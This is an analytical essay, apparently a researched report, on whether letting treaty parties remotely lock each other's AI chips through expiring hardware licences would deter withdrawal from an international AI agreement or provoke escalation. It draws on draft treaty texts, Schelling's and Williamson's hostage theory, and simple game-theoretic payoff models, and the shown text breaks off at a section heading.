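# Whether the threat of remote compute shutdown deters withdrawal from an AI agreement or provokes escalation

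## Remote shutdown of AI chips and the kind of agreement that would rely on it

Remote compute shutdown means stopping or limiting AI chips from a distance, either by sending a command or by refusing to renew a permission that the chips need to run. Some proposals for an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would let the parties do this to one another's hardware, so that a state that left would lose computing power it had come to rely on. One view is that this loss would make leaving not worthwhile. Another is that a state that knows foreigners can shut down its chips will replace them, build capacity in secret or use force. No known agreement includes remote shutdown, so the evidence is indirect and comes from design papers, theories of bargaining and deterrence, and older disputes that are similar in some respects.

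### Why limits on AI fall on chips and data centres

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, and the American company Nvidia is their best-known designer. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to train a leading model, and need more to run it afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the practical reason for starting with chips: they are costly and specialised, frontier work takes thousands of them, and very few manufacturers make them. Inspectors can also count chips and watch the buildings that house them, which they cannot do with ideas.

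The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. The upper limit on training is strict, since by the draft's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much computation.

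*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the same institute, also treats computing power as the main point of intervention, with shutting chips off and monitoring their workloads as the two broad methods. A known weakness of this approach is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, which is why the draft treaty also restricts some research. A shutdown has an advantage over a limit on training alone because existing models also need chips to run.

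### What an exit clause does

A treaty's exit clause sets out how a party may lawfully leave. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw, after giving notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the withdrawal rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 54 lets a party leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 lets a party withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks the likeliest way for an AI agreement to meet those conditions would be for a non-signatory to gain a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

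Withdrawal in this sense is open. Secretly violating the agreement while remaining a party to it calls for different remedies. North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a withdrawal clause may settle little. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and Scher and colleagues observe that sanctions did not stop the weapons programme.

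A state's exit cost is what it would lose by leaving an agreement but keep by staying. In most treaties, this is its reputation and whatever penalties other governments later agree to impose, if they agree on any. With remote shutdown, part of the loss would come from a mechanism built into the state's own AI chips, which could disable them if it left.

### The licence cycle

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, presents the most developed design. It places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can block the chip's work. One of its many uses is to require an operating licence, a cryptographically signed, time-limited permission without which the chip locks or falls back to restricted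 use.

1. **Issue.** A key holder, meaning a state, company or body whose signature the chip requires, signs a licence with an end date. The guarantee processor checks the signature, which the chip's owner cannot forge, and lets the chip work.
2. **Expiry.** The guarantee processor compares the end date with its own clock. Reliable timekeeping inside the enclosure is therefore a design requirement, since an owner who could turn back the clock would never need a second licence.
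3. **Renewal.** Before the date arrives, the owner obtains a fresh licence. The key holder can attach conditions, such as evidence that the chips have kept to agreed uses since the last one.
4. **Refusal.** The key holder declines to sign. It sends nothing.
5. **Lock or fallback.** At expiry the chip either stops or reverts to a "baseline ruleset", a short list of computations that it will always perform.

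The fourth step explains why the design uses a licence that expires instead of a stop command. The owner controls every cable into the data centre and could block a command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch. The drawback is that the chip stops whenever the licence is not renewed, whatever the reason, so a severed link or a wrecked signing facility has the same effect as a deliberate refusal.

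The fifth step largely determines how much a country would lose by leaving the agreement. A hard lock would shut down both its commercial AI services and its training runs. A baseline ruleset might still permit small clusters, or models that the authorities had signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the authorities signed most popular models, most chips that only run models would not need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one. A state that left under those terms could no longer build new systems but could keep using old ones. A permissive baseline is technically risky, because nobody can reliably force owners to update it and any loophole in it stays open.

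Remote shutdown works only if the controls on the chips can withstand tampering by an owner with a state's resources. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two standards of protection. If chips only have to prove what they did, tampering need only leave traces, because a state that wants to look compliant will avoid leaving them. If chips have to restrain future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder bypasses the controls. Shutdown after withdrawal requires the second standard, because a government that has announced its departure has no reason to hide tampering.

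A cheaper version would put the licence check in the firmware, the low-level code that the manufacturer signs. This version could reach existing chips much sooner, but it is weaker because a well-timed voltage disturbance during start-up can make some chips accept unauthorised code.

### Verification, rules and discretion

The same hardware could support different kinds of treaty. In a verification-based agreement, the chips help prove compliance but don't block anything. They might issue signed records showing, for instance, that a model took less than a stated amount of computation, while keeping the details private. If the records reveal a breach, the other parties have to punish it by other means. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips automatically block forbidden computations, and the rules can be changed only with the required signatures, which could include those of several states.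 Discretionary enforcement is the power to choose particular users and restrict their chips, and Petrie and colleagues count operating licences as a form of it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats discretionary powers as a possible supplement to either of the other designs.

The designs differ most when a party leaves the agreement. Under verification alone, the departing party stops sending records but its chips keep running, so the other parties lose only the ability to monitor them. Under discretionary licences, the other parties stop signing the licences that the chips need to run, and the chips shut down.

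Whether a ruleset allows remote shutdown depends on how the chips receive updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. If every chip accepts the same update file, the remaining parties will struggle to keep it from a country that leaves, and that country's chips will keep running under the common rules. If each update is specific to a device, the remaining parties can withhold it, which has the same effect as refusing a licence. An agreement could therefore make remote shutdown possible without mentioning it in the text.

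### Article XV and the two worlds of enforcement

Article XV of the draft agreement published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 is the most directly relevant proposal. It lets a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, with 12 months' notice. During that period, the withdrawing party must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it remains subject to Article XII, which authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on hardware. The drafters say these exit duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

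On paper, then, a state that withdraws already forfeits its AI infrastructure. But the forfeiture depends on that state's cooperation when it has the least reason to cooperate. The notes to the article suggest three possible remedies for parties worried about this. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Or all new chips could carry hardware locks that need continuing approval from several parties, so that the remaining parties could stop approving the licences of a state that left. The parties could also place key infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize it.

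These are still only options in a commentary. The treaty text contains no shutdown switch, and the drafters say they kept to "minimal deterrence methods". Under the first option, the shutdown command could also be blocked unless the party that holds the switch controls the line to it. The licensing scheme avoids that problem and also lets the parties reverse a refusal by signing again.

Finke identifies two enforcement scenarios in the literature on AI agreements. In the first, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. In the second, a violation leads to the usual responses, such as sanctions or a referral to the Security Council. Finke hopes for the first but plans for the second, in which great powers face only minor material constraints and comply mainly to protect their reputations. That motive is uncertain,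 because a good reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI still have something to gain from trading with states without it.

Finke's analysis and Article XV therefore give an exit clause different purposes. Article XV is meant to make withdrawal harmless to the states that stay, and its notes add ways to make it painful for the state that leaves. Finke thinks a plausible way out helps make a state willing to comply, and proposes only four months' notice. Finke also calls the world of shared keys the "more favorable" one, which is true if the keys have the effect their designers intend, but whether they would is disputed.

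### What exists in late 2026

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contain kill switches, after Chinese authorities raised the suspicion. It has since built Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reads data from chips in customers' data centres and can show where they are. Nvidia describes the tool as monitoring only, with no ability to disable a chip, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The tool was voluntary at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that, by Nvidia's count, the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

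In *'Kill switch'*, an opinion column from November, Sharma (2026) finds no widely documented case in which a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledged remotely disabling deployed commercial chips over an export violation. This finding covers only public acknowledgement, so undisclosed capabilities may exist. Sharma also warns, without giving evidence, that the next batch of chips may contain hidden switches.

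American law is moving towards tracking exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic on-site audits as a mechanism, so a chip might satisfy the law without any new electronics. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, though it was not yet law.

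Industry had called such requirements potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

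The act would reveal where a diverted chip is, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) states that the act could not turn the chip off. Foster intends to propose a bill in 2027 that would go further, requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This is the closest thing to the licence cycle in current politics, but it would be controlled by one government, with no treaty behind it. Reuters reported that Foster earlier planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

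Tracking a chip and shutting it down remotely are closely related technically. A chip can establish its rough location by timing replies from a trusted computer nearby. Petrie and colleagues note that if the chip also stops working when it cannot confirm its location, whoever runs that computer can shut the chip down by not replying.

A switch fit for a treaty between rivals is much further off. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated on-chip mechanisms for restricting use as low in readiness, the grade they give technologies that lack working prototypes. They gave their highest grade to data-centre controls, which they say include chip kill switches. A crude switch under guard in a known building may therefore be feasible long before a self-enforcing lock in every chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such a lock would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts: one to four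 years to change the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier work.

### Blocs A and B

In a simple hypothetical case, two blocs, A and B, have signed an agreement with the terms of Article XV and the hardware locks described in its notes. Every large AI chip in either bloc needs a 90-day licence signed by both blocs, and locks without one. Either bloc can therefore lock the other's chips by refusing to sign new licences. B is now considering withdrawal because a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up with both blocs.

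Suppose first that B leaves without notice. If expiry dates are spread evenly over the fleet, B's chips have on average 45 days left to run, and the last one stops on day 90. B has until then to finish a training run, break the locks or make a deal.

Suppose B gives its 12 months' notice on a day when all its licences have just been renewed. Renewals fall due on days 90, 180, 270 and 360. B is still a party on each of those days, so if A refuses to sign on day 90, it punishes B for using a right the treaty grants. If A signs a full licence on day 360, B's chips run until day 450, which is 85 days after B has left. Under Article XV, B should have surrendered or destroyed its large clusters by then. The switch matters if B has not done so, and A must decide by day 360 whether to shorten the last licence.

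The first prediction is that B stays. Its government sees that the chips would lock before it could replace them, and judges that it would lose more than it might gain by racing alone. It pursues its complaint about the outside state within the agreement.

The second prediction is that the switch makes B more dangerous. B's government decides that it cannot let A keep the power to shut down its computing, so before giving any notice, it buys or builds chips that A cannot disable, hides some of them, or prepares to attack the means by which A could enforce a shutdown. If the first prediction is right, B keeps installing licensed chips even as relations with A worsen, but if the second is right, the licensed share of B's computing power starts to fall long before B mentions leaving.

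## Hostages as a way to make a promise believable

The prediction that bloc B stays in the agreement relies on the old practice of giving hostages. A ruler whom nobody trusted could send a child to live at the other side's court, so that breaking the treaty would endanger the child. B puts its computing power at similar risk when it lets bloc A refuse its licences. This can help B too, because A may then make concessions that it would not make in return for B's word alone.

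### What counts as a hostage

A hostage is something one party values and puts in another's power before a promise falls due. The holder can destroy or withhold it without going to court, and the giver keeps it, or gets it back, by doing as promised. *The Giving of Hostages* (2016), an essay on the history of the term, objects that modern usage has lost the idea of giving. Hostages in the older sense were "emissaries of trust", which a kidnapper's victims are not. By that definition, chips with a secret foreign lock are not hostages either, because their owner promised nothing by installing them.

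A penalty, such as a trade sanction, is a loss that others say they will impose after a breach. They must first agree that a breach occurred and then accept the losses they would suffer by imposing the penalty. The holder of a hostage already has the means to impose a loss.

A bond leaves the stake with a neutral party. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied bargaining theory to nuclear strategy, notes that two people who distrust each other may find a third whom both trust to hold the stakes. But such arrangements can fail. In Schelling's example, a house buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, which should force the seller to accept that price, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. A state that wanted to leave an AI agreement could likewise lobby whoever held its bond to return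 it.

Collateral, such as a mortgaged house, is something the holder can use or sell. It compensates a lender if the borrower defaults, but a lender who wants the house may hope for a default.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) surveys models of a "trust game", in which one player decides whether to trust and the other whether to honour that trust. A voluntary hostage can bind the second player by giving them something to lose if they betray the first. It can also compensate the first player for a betrayal and signal what kind of partner the second player is. The signal may matter a good deal for chips, since a government that already plans to leave the agreement has more reason to refuse a remote shutdown mechanism.

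### Promises without a court

Schelling notes that companies count being open to lawsuits as a privilege because it lets them make promises. Few people would lend to a firm they could not sue. States mostly lack a court that can enforce their promises, and a breach may go unseen. Some bargains enforce themselves, as when partners tear a treasure map in half. Otherwise, one side can give the other a hostage, meaning something it would hate to lose.

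Schelling thinks the main drawback of hostages is that neither side can know what the other values. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove he does not dislike her. Schelling imagines sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the old one leaves. He is sure the United States would then never start a nuclear war against Russia, but he is not sure the Russians would be certain of it. He thinks the Soviet government would find it almost impossible to reassure Americans in the same way.

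A state can make hostages of its own people without moving them, by giup up their defence and leaving them at the enemy's mercy where they live. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling calls a standoff between two retaliatory forces equivalent "in some ways" to an exchange of hostages. He concludes that weapons that can kill civilians but cannot find the enemy's missiles are more stabilising, because they give neither side a reason to strike first. The exchange holds only while neither side can use a surprise attack to destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

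### The right size of hostage, and the temptation to keep it

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business. He considered a supplier that must buy equipment useful to only one customer, who can cancel once the supplier has spent the money. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), in which Williamson developed the model, assumes that people are opportunistic and that firms govern most contracts through private arrangements rather than the courts.

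In an invented example of the model, the special equipment costs 30 for each unit of output and making the unit costs another 40, so the supplier breaks even at a price of 70. The customer learns what the goods are worth only after the supplier has bought the equipment. If they turn out to be worth 50 a unit, the customer refuses to pay 70. The supplier then loses the 30 it spent on equipment, and the refusal is wasteful because the goods would now cost only 40 to make.

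Suppose instead that the customer posts a hostage worth 30, which it forfeits if it cancels. When the goods are worth 50, it takes delivery, because it would lose 20 on the purchase but 30 by canceling. When they are worth 35, it cancels, as it should, because the goods are worth less than they would cost to make. If the supplier also values the hostage at 30, it recovers its investment whether or not the customer cancels. A hostage of this size lets the customer leave but makes it pay for the investment the supplier made in reliance on it. A treaty designer who followed this model would match the penalty for withdrawing to the harm that withdrawal does to the other parties, rather than make it as large as possible.

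The supplier can misbehave too. It earns 30 above its production cost by delivering, so if it valued the hostage at 35, it would do better to provoke a cancellation, perhaps with goods that met the letter of the contract but were useless to the customer. The customer can protect itself by offering something that it values but the supplier does not want. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the captor is less likely to keep her. However, a hostage that is useless to the supplier does not compensate it for a cancellation it did not provoke.

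An online summary of Williamson's article rejects the whole argument, saying that the holder will do whatever suits it best when the time comes, whatever the giver has done. This objection is serious if the parties deal only once. If harming the hostage would hurt the holder and gain it nothing, the threat is not believable, and if keeping the hostage is profitable, the giver's good behaviour will not get it back. Repeated dealings weaken the objection, since a holder that seizes a hostage without cause will struggle to obtain another. But a holder that expects to win a contest outright may not care about later deals.

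### Mutual vulnerability and the ABM Treaty

Schelling saw the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as a vast exchange of hostages. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 wrote part of this exchange into law by barring each side from building a missile defence for its whole territory. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. Most people in both countries therefore remained exposed to retaliation, which gave each government a strong reason not to attack first.

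Historians disagree about how far either government chose this exposure. Missile defences of the time could not have stopped a large attack, so both sides gave up less than the text suggests. Cameron (2018), in *The Double Game*, argues that Richard Nixon accepted the limits largely because of domestic politics and never came to believe in mutual vulnerability. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describe sustained American efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, the forces that kept American cities hostage. Schelling had foreseen this behaviour, and thought that the United States had to search for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed.

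Scholars also dispute whether Soviet strategists accepted the American idea of mutual deterrence. Pipes (1977), in *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, argued that they did not. Garthoff (1978), in *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy*, argued that they did. If Pipes was right, the treaty's success owed little to a shared belief in deterrence through hostages.

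Other strategists thought perfect mutual exposure would be a mistake even if both sides accepted it. American threats to defend allies depended partly on the Soviets believing that the United States might strike first, and a secure Soviet deterrent would undermine that belief. Schelling replied that limited reprisals would become more credible once neither side feared an all-out attack.

The end of the ABM Treaty shows a limit to the comparison with chips. The United States gave notice under the treaty's "extraordinary events" clause in December 2001 and left six months later. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. Russia did not threaten American cities over the withdrawal, because the hostages had backed a promise not to attack. A compute switch would have to back a promise to stay in the agreement, which the hostages had never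 done.

### How well compute serves

B's computing power fairly easily meets the requirement that a hostage be valuable to the giver. A can see much of what B earns from AI services and how many people use them, so B has less trouble than Schelling's king in proving that it values its hostage. A's estimate of that value will be wrong if B has hidden chips, or if B's leaders care mainly about military systems that the licences do not cover. B also gives up little by posting this hostage, because it can keep using its chips for as long as it honours the agreement, whereas a cash bond would tie up money.

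The main difficulty is that a rival may profit from disabling the chips even when nobody has broken a promise. A captor seldom gains much by harming a princess, but A could gain customers, time and perhaps a military advantage by locking B's data centres. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If A had that lead and stopped B's development for 90 days while continuing its own, the lead would grow to about ten months, assuming that the two otherwise advanced at the same pace. Schelling preferred weapons that could hurt an enemy but not disarm it, whereas a shutdown both hurts and disarms.

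A could gain from threatening a shutdown even if it had no use for the shutdown itself. In Schelling's example, Angelo in *Measure for Measure* has no reason to torture his prisoner until the man's sister comes to plead for him. Angelo can then demand something from her in return for not carrying out the torture. A could likewise demand an unrelated concession before signing B's next licence. *Commitment, Coercion and Markets* argues that trade needs both institutions that enforce contracts and institutions that stop those with coercive power from abusing people's property. Likewise, in an AI agreement, a hostage enforces the agreement, but B also needs some assurance that A will not abuse its control over the hostage.

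Williamson's remedy of sending the plainer daughter is hard to apply here. It would mean locking chips that B values but whose loss gives A little advantage, such as those that run B's public services. But an agreement to limit dangerous AI most needs to lock the chips that B could use for frontier development, and B's loss of those chips helps A most.

For B's chips to work as a hostage, B's good behaviour must also be enough to keep them running. Aarne and Petrie consider having each bloc build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to build one that the other could not open. They advise against the same swap for the guarantee processor, because A could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict B's chips in unexpected ways. A could then disable the chips at any time, even if B had behaved well, and blame a technical fault.

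The hardware B has put up as a hostage should survive a lock, and a new licence would restart it. Developers could resume a training run from a saved copy, but they could not recover the lost months, and customers who had moved to another supplier might stay there. Refusing a licence for a few days is therefore much closer to reversible than refusing it for a year.

Chips also lose value as newer ones overtake them. Suppose B has 100 units of licensed computing power and then buys the same number of new chips, each twice as fast, outside the licence scheme. Its total is now 300 units, and A can lock only a third of it. If new chips take over frontier work as quickly as Petrie and Aarne estimate, an ageing stock would stop being a strong pledge within about four years. The pledge stays strong only if every new generation of chips has the same lock, so B must keep supplying new hostages, like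 the successive classes in Schelling's kindergarten.

### Blocs A and B with different exposure

Whether both blocs are equally exposed depends on the design of the agreement and on how much each relies on AI. The versions below use invented scores. In the first two, a bloc loses 100 points if its own chips lock and gains 30 if its rival's do. In every version, both blocs have kept their promises so far.

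If only B's compute can be shut down remotely, A gains 30 by refusing B's licences without cause, and B cannot retaliate in the same way. Only A's reputation, its trade with B, its fear of an attack or something similar could restrain it. The arrangement makes B's promise believable, but A has pledged nothing in return. B might still accept it. Schelling thought a one-sided hostage could be better than none where the danger was a surprise attack, and B may prefer a lock on its compute to the risk that A bombs data centres that A cannot control.

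When both blocs are equally exposed, either would gain 30 from an unprovoked refusal and then lose 100 when the other retaliated, so both should refrain. An advantage of the licence scheme is that A cannot remove B's power to retaliate by locking B's chips, because B needs no AI chips to withhold a signature. This satisfies Schelling's condition for a stable exchange.

Different expiry dates can still upset the balance. Suppose B's 90-day licences expire on day 90, while A renewed its own on day 89. If A refuses to renew B's, B's chips stop on day 90 but A's run until day 179, so for 89 days only A's chips work. A might accept the later loss of its own chips if it believed that those 89 days would decide the contest. Giving both blocs the same expiry date would remove this head start.

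In the last version, A depends on AI far more than B does. A would lose 100 points in a lock and B only 20. Because A is ahead, B would gain 40 points if A's chips stopped, while A would gain only 10 if B's stopped. After the other bloc retaliates, an unprovoked refusal would leave A 90 points worse off but B 20 points better off. The same rule therefore deters the bloc that relies more on AI from refusing first, but gives the other a reason to do so. It also does little to keep B in the agreement, since B would lose only 20 points by leaving.

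A could reduce the temptation by putting only 30% of its computing power under the lock. If losses and gains fell in proportion, B would gain 12 from locking A's chips and lose 20 in return, while A would gain 10 and lose 30. Neither bloc would then profit from an unprovoked refusal. But A would lose only 30 by withdrawing, instead of 100, because 70% of its computing power would keep running.

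## When losing compute costs more than leaving gains

B's chips work as a hostage only if B would lose more with them than it could gain by leaving the agreement. The case that a remote shutdown deters withdrawal rests on this comparison. To deter is to prevent an act by threatening to make it costly, and what counts is how the costs look to the government considering the act. B's government would have to believe four things:

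1. B needs the chips that A could lock.
2. B could not replace them soon.
3. The shutdown would work.
4. B would lose more by it than leaving would bring.

A government has good reason to stay in the agreement if it believes all four, but it has little to fear from A if it thinks it can do without the chips, buy others or break the locks.

### How safe the premises are

The assumption that B needs chips looks like the safest one, but it weakens as better algorithms reduce the number required. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that if the limit on computation had to fall, preventing violations at known facilities would remain feasible but finding hidden facilities would become intractable. B might then get what it wanted from a small hidden cluster that no licence covered.

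A state that lost its compute would be slow to replace it at present. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggested that the parties could spread production across countries to keep it that way. Nobody knows how long a determined state would need to build its own supply chain, and Barnett and Scher (2025) list this as an open research question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

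B must also expect the lock to hold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a licence built into the chip's circuitry, in which blocks of the chip each have a usage allowance. When a block's allowance runs out, it halts the logic it controls, and the resulting faults make the whole chip useless. But the same paper classes enforcement inside the hardware as largely theoretical, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a mechanism that resists a determined adversary may be difficult to design. Firmware locks are a quicker but weaker option. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours regular authorisation for chips, says firmware measures are not meant to give perfect security.

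Even a lock with an even chance of working might deter B from leaving, because B would be gambling on its failure. The lock has to be more reliable if B has more to gain by leaving.

### Aarne and Petrie's model

In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can either keep to their agreement or defect. A bloc defects by secretly breaking the rules. The other bloc eventually notices and abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows. Open withdrawal leads to the same race but gives the rival earlier warning.

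In the model, a working agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning the race is worth U(W), so a bloc with a U(W) of 2 values winning twice as much as the agreement. Losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. P(doom) is the probability of such a catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that the bloc that defects first wins the race if there is no catastrophe.

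A defector escapes catastrophe with probability 1 − P(doom), and then wins with probability P(W|D). It gets nothing in any other case. The expected value of defecting is therefore the value of winning multiplied by both probabilities, and keeping to the agreement is better when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If this condition is met, the situation is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, but would race if it expected the other to race, so the agreement could still fail.

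Aarne and Petrie suppose, as an illustration, that winning is worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They go higher because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future and could start a war. With these values, defection is better than staying only if the chance of winning exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. The appendix gives this figure, but the main text puts the limit at 75%, which is slightly too high because defection is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, compared with 1 for staying.

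That slip is trivial, but the appendix also contains a more serious one. It states that cooperation is stable if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), whatever the defector's chance of winning. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), which follows from setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality, the best case for a defector. The two formulas agree when winning is worth 2. When it is worth 1.5, the printed threshold is 67% and the correct one is 33%, so the printed rule is merely too cautious. When it is worth 3, the figures are reversed, and the printed rule is dangerous. Under that rule, the agreement counts as stable at a 40% risk of catastrophe, yet a bloc that was sure to win would get 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 by defecting, more than the 1 it would get by cooperating. The 74% bound does not depend on this rule and still stands.

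The value of winning matters more than either slip. If it rises from 1.5 to 2, the defector's chance of winning must stay below about 56%, instead of 74%, to deter defection. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that defection then becomes "extremely tempting" and that it would take a 33% risk of catastrophe to offset the temptation. They chose 1.5 as a middle value. A government nearly indifferent to gains beyond what it already had would put the value close to 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it between 2 and 10.

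### Adding a shutdown to the model

Aarne and Petrie do not include a remote shutdown in these calculations, but it is easy to add one. The numbers in this extension are invented, not theirs. Suppose B would have a 70% chance of winning the race if its chips kept running after it left, and a 30% chance if they locked. If the shutdown works with probability s, B's overall chance is 0.7 − 0.4s. With winning worth 2 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, leaving is worth

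2 × 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.4s) = 1.26 − 0.72s.

Without a shutdown, leaving is worth 1.26 and B goes. If the shutdown has an even chance of working, leaving is worth 0.90 and B stays. The two options are equal when s is about 0.36, so even a lock that B thought more likely to fail than to work could keep it in the agreement. The result changes a good deal with the value of winning:

| Value of winning | Leaving, no shutdown | Leaving, shutdown works half the time | Leaving, shutdown certain | Reliability needed to deter |
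|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.41 | None, since B stays anyway |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 82% |
| 4 | 2.52 | 1.80 | 1.08 | Even 100% is too little |

At these odds, the shutdown affects B's decision only if B values winning at between about 1.6 and 3.7. Below that range, B would stay anyway, and above it, B would prefer a 30% chance of winning to the certainty of the agreement. A government that expected victory to bring lasting dominance could easily be above the range, and the other parties would most want to keep such a government in the agreement.

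Replacement chips have a similar effect. Suppose winning is worth 2 again, and B has enough unlicensed chips to raise its chance of winning after a shutdown from 30% to 50%. The lock then has to be 72% reliable, twice the reliability needed before. If the unlicensed chips raise B's chance above about 56%, no lock will deter it.

Other changes favour the agreement. So far, the shutdown hurts B only by making victory less likely, but it would also deprive B of AI services that its economy uses. If that loss is worth 0.2, the reliability the shutdown needs falls from 36% to 28%. The 70% chance of winning also assumes that B gets a head start, perhaps by leaving without notice. If B gave the 12 months' notice in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, A would have time to prepare. If that cut B's chance of winning to 50%, leaving would be worth 0.90 even without a shutdown. The lock is therefore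 most useful against a party that leaves abruptly.

### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad is convenient but unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Leaving becomes more attractive if defeat is worth something. With their original values of 1.5 and 10% and a 70% chance of winning, raising the value of defeat from 0 to 0.3 raises the value of leaving from 0.95 to 1.03, and the agreement is no longer stable.

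A catastrophe may also be much worse than defeat, which has the opposite effect. Suppose B rates it at −3 and winning is again worth 2. Leaving without any shutdown is then worth 1.26 − 0.3 = 0.96, so B stays in the agreement because it fears the race itself. In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for both possibilities: the loser of a safe race may still share some of the benefits, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of a safe win. They find that a joint pause is in both states' interests if the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

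One of their scenarios, involving two unequal blocs, is less comforting. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard, which fears catastrophe less, sees a small chance to overtake and keeps racing. A reliable lock on the laggard's chips would remove most of that chance, so remote shutdown could restrain the laggard even though fear of catastrophe does not.

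Aarne and Petrie's model also leaves out timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a continuous-time game in which each player chooses when to deploy its system. The first to deploy wins the prize only if its system turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the probability of alignment depends on when the system is deployed. With an average of 45 days before its chips' licences expire, B might rush its system into use and skip safety work. The lock would then raise the risk of catastrophe while reducing B's chance of winning.

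A fixed risk of catastrophe also implies that, if the risk is high enough, even a state that is certain to win will not defect, a result Aarne and Petrie call "obviously unrealistic". In practice, a state with such a lead could slow down and use part of its lead to make its systems safer.

The calculation covers only B's choice. If A values winning as highly as B does, a successful shutdown after B leaves gives A a 70% chance of winning, which is worth 1.26 to A, compared with 1 for the agreement. A would then prefer that B leave, which is one reason B might fear that A would abuse its key.

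### Whether verification or fixed rules hold better

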